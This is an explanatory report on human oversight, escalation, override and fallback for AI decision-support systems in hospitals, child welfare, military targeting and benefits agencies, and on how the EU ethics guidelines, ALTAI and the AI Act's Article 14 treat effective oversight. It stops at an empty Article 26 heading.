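# Human oversight, escalation, override and fallback in AI decision support for high-stakes settings

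## How AI decision support works and why people are asked to supervise it

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking, alert or recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Hospitals, child-protection agencies, courts and armed forces use such systems. Many of the newer ones use machine learning, which means developers fit them to records of past cases instead of writing rules by hand. People worry about these systems most in high-stakes settings, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of their life, health, liberty, livelihood or custody of a child, and is hard to undo.

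Human oversight is the usual safeguard. An organisation assigns a person, the overseer, to check the system's output and gives them the power to intervene. The overseer may pass a doubtful case to someone with more competence or authority (escalation), decide against the system's output (override), or switch to another procedure when the system fails or cannot be trusted (fallback). Whether this works depends a good deal on what the software does and what it leaves to the overseer.

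### Three systems in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software computes a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department and on the wards, and that a score above the hospital's threshold sets off an alert. A doctor or nurse then looks at the patient and decides about tests and antibiotics; the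 model does not order them. By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the current version in August 2025.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a screening score since 2016 to help call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. They make more than 80 such decisions a day. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), before the tool was introduced, screeners could not read all the available records in time and were inconsistent with one another, sending almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and dismissing one in four of the highest-risk ones. The tool turns administrative records into a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

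When the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. When the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven years old, it preselects dismissal. Supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they regularly do. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score.

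What the score predicts needs some care. A current web page, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years, which is not the same thing as a judge ordering removal. A judge may leave a child in danger at home, or remove one who was safe. Developers have to train on an outcome that somebody recorded, so the screener is often checking a forecast of a stand-in. (The first version also predicted repeat referrals. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.)

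Military planners use decision support to choose what to strike. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), in the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Palantir's Maven system picked out potential targets from satellite images and other intelligence, and Anthropic's language model Claude helped planners sort the material and set priorities. Humans made the decisions. The article cites a Washington Post report of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work at once and planners can draw up lists in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, but it gives an idea of the pace an overseer may have to keep.

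*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides what such software does into description, prediction and recommendation. Picking vehicles out of a satellite image is description, the sepsis score is prediction, and the preselected investigation in Allegheny County comes close to recommendation, which leaves the least for the person to work out.

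### Advice and automated action

In all three cases, nothing happens until a person acts. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets with no further human input once someone has activated it. For Blanchard and Bruun, the difference is that people can die at once if the weapon misidentifies a target, whereas the same mistake in a decision support system does harm only if somebody acts on it. Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats the human as part of the definition, since the software may propose a person as a target but an operator makes the final decision.

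That definition covers software that more or less makes the decision as well as software that has little effect on it. Someone who approves every recommendation unread still holds the formal decision, and Blanchard and Bruun warn of this "passive approver". By contrast, Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

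*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a finer scale from engineering psychology. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The scale for the decision stage has ten levels and is based on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before acting. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without involving anyone.

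The sepsis model automates most of the gathering and nearly all of the analysis, and leaves deciding and acting to clinicians. The Allegheny tool works in much the same way in the middle of its range, but at the extremes it also automates part of the decision, because the default stands unless a supervisor changes it. An autonomous weapon is highly automated at all four stages. The scheme is useful mainly because it shows that a system can be automated to different degrees at different stages. Critics object that the ladder itself assumes more automation always means less human control.

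### How such a system errs

A *false alarm* is a harmless case that sets off an alarm, and a *miss* is a dangerous case that does not. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that do not.

A hypothetical hospital uses a software triage aid to flag arriving patients who may be in danger. Of 1,000 patients it assesses, 100 are in danger. The aid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

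| | In danger (100) | Not in danger (900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 correct alarms | 90 false alarms | 180 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 810 correct all-clears | 820 |

The aid makes 100 errors in all. Half of its alarms are false, even though it is right 90% of the time, because it wrongly flags 90 of the 900 patients without the condition and correctly flags 90 of the 100 who have it.

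The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of alerts that are false alarms. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, and for each system they picked the threshold at which Epic's model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis, and specificity was 83%. At those rates, the model flags about 25 of the 41 patients with sepsis in every 1,000, and about 163 of the 959 without it. Only 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with between 20% and 26% at the other three systems.

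The model performs reasonably well on the usual measure. Given one patient who will develop sepsis and one who will not, it scores the sepsis patient higher 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of alerts are correct when counted per hospital stay, but only about 4% when counted per individual prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but, as Wong and colleagues point out, does not improve accuracy.

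A total of 100 errors also doesn't show how serious each error is. A missed patient may die, while a false alarm may take up ten minutes of a nurse's time. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Someone has to choose the balance between them, usually before the overseer has seen any patients.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a system's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it puts at 80% turn out as predicted. If the triage aid attached "90% likely to be in danger" to every alarm, it would be badly calibrated, because only 90 of the 180 flagged patients (50%) are in danger. A model can rank patients very well and still be badly calibrated, since halving all its probabilities would change its calibration but not its ranking. Overseers need well-calibrated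 probabilities because they have to weigh them against what they can see for themselves.

Many scores are not probabilities, so an 18 out of 20 in Allegheny County does not mean 90%. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a score of 30 means. Wong and colleagues note that outside evaluations of the original version of Epic's sepsis model found poor calibration as well as poor ranking, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

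### Bainbridge's ironies

In the triage table, a nurse who reviews only the alarms checks 180 patients and can at best identify the 90 false alarms. The 10 missed cases are among the 820 all-clears, or one in 82, so finding them takes close attention to a long run of results that are nearly all correct.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this predicament in *Ironies of Automation*, decades before the present systems existed. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where a computer is in control and a person stands by for abnormal situations. In her argument, a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator must then monitor the machine and do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the rare and difficult part.

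Rare and difficult cases need the most skill, but operators no longer get the practice that maintains it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while novices made it swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored for years may have become a novice again, and will discover this in an emergency. Operators also lose knowledge they don't use, because people more easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not have.

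Someone who takes over suddenly can't know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Watching is also hard. Drawing on vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Moreover, the plant installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator is told to check its decisions. If the computer takes in more factors, and faster, the operator cannot follow its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. When the two disagree, it is unclear why the operator's answer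 should take priority. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which need a person least often, may therefore need the most spending on training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's experiments, and not all of it applies to decision support. Call screeners in Allegheny County still handle every report, so they don't lose practice as someone watching dials does. Staff on a ward with 24 false alerts for each true one are not watching a system where nothing happens. But the impossible task the paper describes applies almost unchanged. So does its remark that operators who follow a computer's instructions get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than those who work out the steps alone. Later researchers added automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output too readily, which Bainbridge's paper does not name.

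### Two reasons to keep a person there

One reason to keep an overseer despite all this is to catch errors. This treats the person as a part of the system like any other, whose contribution the hospital can measure. If the triage aid alone makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients and the aid with a nurse makes 70, the nurse is worth keeping. If the aid with a nurse makes 110, the hospital should change the arrangement or remove the nurse. Most of Allegheny County's stated objectives for its tool are of this kind: fewer missed dangers, fewer needless investigations, and more consistent use of the records.

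The other reason is to ensure that a person makes the decision, can give reasons for it and will answer for it. Bainbridge made a related point, that people would stay in automated systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems without them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a legal argument for human judgement in war. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that international humanitarian law binds the humans who use a system, not the system itself. Those who plan, order or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that determination. Software may inform their judgement, but a person who attacks on the strength of its output alone is serving as a "human rubber stamp".

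The ICRC also expects human judgement to reduce harm, so in its account the two aims go together, but it is possible to achieve one without the other. An officer who approves fifty strikes without reading them, all of which happen to be lawful, lets no error through but hasn't really decided anything. A nurse who assesses every patient afresh does make each decision, but may still increase the number of errors from 100 to 110. A second program that checks the first might catch more mistakes than the nurse could, but then no person would have made the decision.

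## Human agency and oversight in the 2019 EU expert group guidelines

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, give roughly these two reasons for human oversight in one sentence: to protect human autonomy and to prevent other harmful effects. The guidelines also name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as three forms of oversight. The terms are still used, for example by Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), who discuss oversight under these headings and propose a framework based on risk.

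### Who wrote the guidelines, and what standing they have

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other bodies. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it met nine times in nine months, and acknowledges that many people, including members of the group, criticised the timetable.

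The guidelines are not legally binding, because an expert group can't make law, and they are not an official position of the Commission. But the Commission welcomed them in a formal Communication on the day they came out, and encouraged developers and users of AI to apply them. Smuha notes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and rarely responds to their reports in this way.

The guidelines start from fundamental rights and derive four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result). They then turn these principles into seven more concrete requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, and the second is technical robustness and safety. The other five cover privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups,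 effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

The guidelines base the requirement for human agency and oversight on respect for human autonomy. They cover fallback under a separate requirement, technical robustness, so a hospital has to consult both to find out what its overseer should be able to do and what should happen when the software fails. An assessment list turns each requirement into questions for developers and deployers.

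It wasn't clear at first that the guidelines covered decision support. The draft defined AI as systems that act in the physical or digital world. In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, a response published by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues pointed out that a statistical model that only assists a human decision-maker doesn't act in either. The group kept much the same definition, but it included "algorithmic decision support systems" in the scope of its 2020 assessment list.

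### What human agency demands

The group wanted users to have the knowledge and tools to understand a system and work with it "to a satisfactory degree" and, where possible, to assess or challenge it. To understand the triage aid, a nurse would need to know, among other things, that half of its alarms are false. To assess an alarm, the nurse would need to see which measurements set it off. Challenging it would require a way to record the disagreement and someone who responds. The guidelines don't spell out these requirements or define "satisfactory", and a supplier that keeps its model secret could easily cite "where possible" as a reason not to let users assess or challenge it.

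The same clause warns against systems that steer people's behaviour by means they can't easily detect. It ends with users' right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The guidelines use "user" for both the person who uses the system and the person who lives with the result. In decision support these are usually different people, such as a call screener and a family, or a nurse and a patient. Tools that help the screener understand a score help the family only if the screener uses them well. The 2020 list is clearer because it separates "end-users" from "subjects". The word "solely" is also a problem. Read literally, it means the right does not cover a decision that a person formally made, even if that person approved the software's recommendation without reading it.

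### The three forms of oversight

The group defined each form as something a person is able to do:

- *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene "in every decision cycle of the system".
- *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and can monitor its operation.
- *Human-in-command* means that a person can oversee everything the system does, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide "when and how to use the system" in a particular situation.

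Being in command can include deciding not to use the system, setting how much discretion people have while using it, or making sure someone can override its decisions. The group added that public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate.

All three are capabilities, so an organisation can have them without using any of them. An officer who approves fifty strikes without reading them still meets the definition of human-in-the-loop, because the officer could have intervened in each one.

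The group also conceded that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It gave no reasons, but a system can produce too many outputs for staff to review. Epic's sepsis model, for example, rescores each patient every 15 minutes, which produces 2,880 scores a day on a 30-bed ward. Constant intervention can also be undesirable, because a nurse who second-guesses every output may add more errors than they remove, and in an emergency the review causes delay.

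Under the final guidelines, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had instead tied testing to the system's degree of autonomy. The draft rule would have required little testing for decision support such as the triage aid, which has hardly any autonomy because it only advises. Under the final rule, the hospital has to consider how much oversight the nurse can really exercise, which is not much for the 820 all-clears.

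The guidelines call for more testing when there is less human oversight, but they don't specify how much extra testing makes up for a missing overseer. People could also easily read the rule in reverse, as permission to test less because a nurse is watching. Testing less would be safe only if the nurse caught the errors that testing would have found.

The draft stated more plainly than the final text that someone using an AI system at work should be allowed to deviate from its recommendations, though it did not contain the three forms of oversight. In the final text, override became one of the things that human-in-command "can include". This looks like a step backwards for a call screener or a nurse, because whoever is in command may also decide not to let them override the system.

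### Applying the forms to the triage aid

Suppose the hospital puts a nurse in the loop. The group never defined a decision cycle, so the nurse's workload and which patients the nurse reviews depend on how the term is interpreted. If each alarm is a cycle, the nurse reviews 180 patients per 1,000, which takes 30 hours at ten minutes each, and never sees the 10 missed cases. If each assessment is a cycle, the nurse reviews all 1,000, which takes about 167 hours and leaves little reason to buy the aid. The definition of human-in-the-loop also doesn't specify what the nurse is shown or whose view should prevail in a disagreement.

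A person on the loop would work on the aid's design and watch its performance. They might have to choose between the present threshold and a lower one that raises sensitivity to 95% but cuts specificity to 80%. For every 1,000 patients, the aid would then find five more in danger but produce 90 more false alarms, which would take another 15 hours of nursing time. The definition puts a person in a position to make that choice but includes no guidance on how to make it or what to monitor. If the aid's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, missed patients would triple from 10 to 30, but someone counting alarms could easily overlook this because alarms would drop only from 180 to 160.

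Under the human-in-command approach, the medical director could decide that the aid should not be used for children, that nurses may override it, or that the hospital should not use it at all. The guidelines don't specify what evidence should inform these decisions, or who holds this power if the aid starts behaving oddly while the director is asleep.

Organisations can tick as many forms of oversight as apply on the 2020 list, so the hospital can choose more than one. The triage aid probably needs all three, since the nurse can't detect a slow decline in its performance and the director isn't there to assess the patient.

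### Other uses of "on the loop"

In writing on weapons and automation, a person "on the loop" usually watches a system while it runs and can stop it before it does harm. This is close to level 6 on the scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, where the computer allows a limited time for a veto. The expert group's definition instead places human intervention in the design cycle and includes only monitoring during operation. Lawyers who cite the guidelines sometimes omit the intervention in the design cycle. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, attributes the three models to the guidelines but describes human-on-the-loop only as ongoing monitoring.

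As a result, two hospitals could both truthfully claim to have a human on the loop even if one has a nurse at a live screen who can cancel an all-clear within seconds and the other has a committee that reviews the aid every three months. The claim means little unless the hospital also explains when the person can step in and what they can change.

### The fallback clause

Under the technical robustness and safety requirement, the group asked for safeguards that enable a fallback plan when problems arise. Its examples were a system switching from a statistical to a rule-based procedure, or asking for a human operator before continuing. If the triage aid lost its feed of laboratory results, it might switch to scoring patients by fixed rules on pulse, breathing and blood pressure.

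The second option, asking for a human operator, suits a system that acts by itself because it makes the system pause. A decision aid already waits for a person, so this option adds something only if the aid also warns the nurse that its output is unreliable or calls in somebody else, such as a senior doctor.

A footnote adds that designers should also consider scenarios where a human cannot intervene immediately, but the group left the solution to them. The other safeguards can fail together in such a scenario, for example when the aid has escalated a case and the only nurse on duty is resuscitating another patient.

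The guidelines have no separate clause on escalation. The closest item is a question under fairness about whether people know how and to whom they can report bias, discrimination or poor performance.

### The assessment questions and the 2020 revision

The 2019 assessment list asked organisations whether they had safeguards against overconfidence in the system and overreliance on it at work. It asked who the "human in control" was, and when or with what tools that person could intervene. For self-learning or autonomous systems, it asked about a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether this would end the process entirely, end it partly or hand control to a human. It also asked whether the organisation had set thresholds and procedures to trigger a fallback plan, and whether anyone had tested that plan.

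The group doubted that the list was ready. Smuha explains that members had planned to test it on real cases before publication but ran out of time, so they proposed a public trial. The trial ran from June to December 2019, and the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) puts the number of participating stakeholders at more than 350. The group published the revised version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020.

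| Topic | 2019 list | ALTAI (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Safeguards in work processes | Whether the system could cause it in end-users, and procedures to avoid it |
| Overseer | Who is in control, when, and with what tools | Which of the three forms apply; whether overseers have had specific training |
| Stopping | For self-learning or autonomous systems; whether the procedure stops everything, stops part or hands over to a human | For any system; whether a stop button or safe procedure exists |
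| Fallback | Thresholds and procedures that trigger a tested plan | "Tested failsafe fallback plans" and procedures that trigger them |
| Low confidence | No separate question | A procedure for results with a low confidence score |

ALTAI's question on training is a clear improvement, given what Bainbridge wrote about operators losing their skills. (ALTAI also has a question about de-skilling, under a different requirement.) But ALTAI dropped the question about who is in control. To answer that question, a hospital has to name a nurse or doctor and a moment when that person can act, whereas it can tick "human-in-the-loop" without naming anyone.

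The stop question now covers more systems but requires less detail about each. Staff need to know whether a stop will shut down all of the triage aid or only part of it. A full stop leaves the nurses with no triage support, while a partial stop might disable only the faulty part.

The question on low confidence covers cases the fallback question misses, because a system can work properly overall and still report low confidence for one patient. Handling such cases depends on how well the system's confidence scores are calibrated. If a triage aid gave every alarm a confidence of 90%, the procedure for low confidence would never start.

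ALTAI repeats two of the guidelines' statements only in its glossary, namely that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable" and that less oversight calls for more testing. Someone who reads only the questions will miss both.

### Criticisms and replies

Some critics objected to who wrote the text. Loi and colleagues counted 24 business representatives among the expert group's 52 members, against 17 academics and five people from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, reported that industry representatives had succeeded in deleting the principles meant to be non-negotiable. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" in a piece republished as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also thought it was the best text on the subject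 in the world.

Smuha replies that no faction could impose its views because the group adopted the document by consensus, and that every member signed although each could have written a dissent. This doesn't fully answer Klöver and Fanta, who describe things being kept out of the text, since consensus prevents a faction from adding things on its own but makes it easier to block them. Smuha can point to a surviving passage under which developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

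For oversight, the more serious problem is that organisations assess their own systems and have no measure of success. The group expressly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. It reasonably presents the questions as a prompt for reflection, and the draft had already warned that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes". But a hospital could therefore answer yes to every oversight question without knowing whether the nurse reduces the aid's 100 errors to 70 or raises them to 110.

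ALTAI recommends tracking the system's false positives and false negatives, but it has no question about how many of the system's mistakes the overseer catches, or how many of its correct outputs the overseer wrongly overturns. Smuha defends the general approach on the grounds that ethical problems differ with context, so a one-size-fits-all list would not work. This is a good reason not to set the same pass mark for hospitals and banks, but a weaker reason for leaving out measurement, since ALTAI could have recommended that each organisation choose its own measure and record the result.

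The legal scholar Riikka Koulu goes further and doubts that human oversight is an effective remedy. *Human control over automation* (Koulu, 2020) argues that EU policy documents ignore earlier research on how poorly people control automated systems. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) adds that oversight appeals to lawyers because it is easy to implement and observe, and that it could become "an empty procedural shell" which justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. The first criticism is a little harsh on the expert group, which asked about overreliance and admitted that constant intervention is often impossible. But the group asked only whether safeguards exist, so ineffective ones would pass. In a harsher journalistic review, The Next Web (2022) rated the oversight requirement "poor", partly because keeping a human in the loop depends on competent people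 at every level.

Another criticism is that the guidelines are voluntary. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supported their aims but called them only a first step; the digital rights organisation's European policy manager had sat in the group. Smuha thinks this criticism should be directed at the Commission, which had asked for a non-binding text, rather than at the group. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the group did urge the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Koulu expected binding rules to adopt the solutions proposed in ethics guidelines, and the EU's AI Act did so for human oversight, which Article 14 makes a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

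## What makes oversight effective: conditions and legal duties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, but the Act doesn't define the word. A definition matters because an organisation can easily make oversight nominal by having a person sign every decision without any real chance to change one. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can change the outcome and can tell when there is good reason to.

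Human oversight in Poland's employment offices was nominal. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers had the authority to override the category. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

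### The four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions, all needed to reliably avert a harm: causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know about the harm and the action), self-control (they are able to carry out the action) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out). Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

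At a hypothetical benefits agency, software flags claims that the agency has probably overpaid, and a reviewer confirms or cancels each flag. The target is 200 cases in a 400-minute shift, or two minutes per case. The reviewer sees the flag and a short summary, but not the claimant's record. Of the 200 flags, 20 are wrong.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. A broken button, or an objection that nobody considers, is only a "pseudo-option". When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no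 power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The benefits reviewer has more power, because cancelling a flag stops the demand for repayment. But the reviewer can't change the threshold that produces the flags, or put a case on hold until the record arrives.

Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

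The benefits reviewer clearly fails this condition, because without the record they can't tell a wrong flag from a correct one. Their power to override can therefore do harm. If they cancelled 20 flags at random, they would on average cancel 2 wrong ones and 18 correct ones, which would raise the agency's errors from 20 to 36.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Overseers may lack it if they are badly short of sleep or if the job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The benefits reviewer may have enough self-control at the start of a shift but much less by case 180.

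The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", which it says operators can exercise only if they don't fear consequences from their employer for overriding. This changes the meaning a good deal, because a rested, attentive reviewer whose manager penalises overrides has self-control in the original sense but little agency.

To have fitting intentions for the role, the overseer must intend to reduce risks, with due regard for the interests of others. Sterz and colleagues give the counterexample of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour. More often, the problem is probably something like a throughput target. If each cancelled flag takes eight extra minutes to justify in writing, a reviewer who cancels 10 flags finishes 160 cases instead of 200, and can meet the target only by confirming everything.

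Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put volume above accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as a failure of intentions, since the staff had the power and the understanding to override the system, at least in theory. It seems a little unfair to blame the employees' intentions when management set the targets, and the EDPS adds that individual operators should not bear sole responsibility for meeting the conditions for effective oversight.

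Conflicts of this kind are common in decision support because the overseer is usually also the decision-maker. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work could make overseers more likely to have suitable intentions, but says that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests.

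All four conditions are necessary, so fixing one may achieve nothing. A reviewer who gets the full record but still has only two minutes per case does not have time to read it, and one who gets ten minutes but no record can only reread the same summary. With both, a reviewer can handle 40 cases per shift, so the agency needs five times as many reviewers, which may cost more than the software saves.

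### Responsibility, and a weakness in the definition

Sterz and colleagues note that philosophers commonly require causal power, knowledge and self-control for moral responsibility. They therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, the benefits reviewer is not morally responsible for failing to spot the wrong flags, even though the reviewer's name is on every file.

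People's sense of their own role seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt they had contributed less to the crash, than participants who had one. The result concerns how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. But it suggests that the conditions affect each other, since people who can't change anything may also feel that they know less.

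The definition relies on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot requires different powers from overseeing a hiring tool. They also count knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the overseer's aims, which is a harder problem because a hospital can't be sure in advance that its triage nurse knows enough. It has to measure whether the nurse reduces the aid's errors or adds to them. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why oversight fails than for certifying that it works.

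### What Article 14 requires of providers

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops or markets a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A system can count as high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration, justice and access to essential services. The benefits software would probably fall under essential services. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, and applies to AI that is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of such a product.

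A system stays in the high-risk class even when a person is in charge, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the draft classification guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. However, a provider may be able to avoid that class by judging for itself that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk. No authority checks this judgment before launch, but the provider must document it and authorities can ask to see the document. One of the permitted grounds is that the system is "not meant to replace or influence" an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may over-rely on a system whatever its provider meant it to do.

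According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must also enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table matches these five things and the main duty of deployers to the four conditions, largely as Sterz and colleagues do, and adds what each leaves open for the benefits reviewer.

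| Duty | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Whether the reviewer sees the claimant's record |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Whether awareness reduces the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Whether the flag is right in this case |
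| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | Whether the reviewer has time to do so, or pays a price for it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Causal power, self-control | Who does the work after the stop |
| Deployer appoints people with competence, training, authority and support | Epistemic access, causal power | How much time counts as support |

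The Act requires the provider to make override and a safe stop possible, whereas the 2019 guidelines left override optional. The duties concerning knowledge are less complete. Sterz and colleagues observe that the five abilities include understanding the system's output but do not mention its input. Even if the provider explained perfectly what a flag means and the error rates were known, the reviewer would still be unable to tell which 20 of the 200 are wrong.

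The largest gap concerns intentions. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to this condition, since the law regulates what people do, not why. They suggest that fines give companies a strong incentive to comply. But fining an agency may not help much if its reviewers still face a target that rewards confirming every flag.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. A second check catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose one checker misses, on average, 20 of every 100 false matches. A second checker who is just as good and makes mistakes independently would reduce that to 4, while one who simply goes along with the first would leave it at 20.

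The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies if EU or national law treats a second check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception could remove the second check where people need it most.

### What Article 26 requires of deployers

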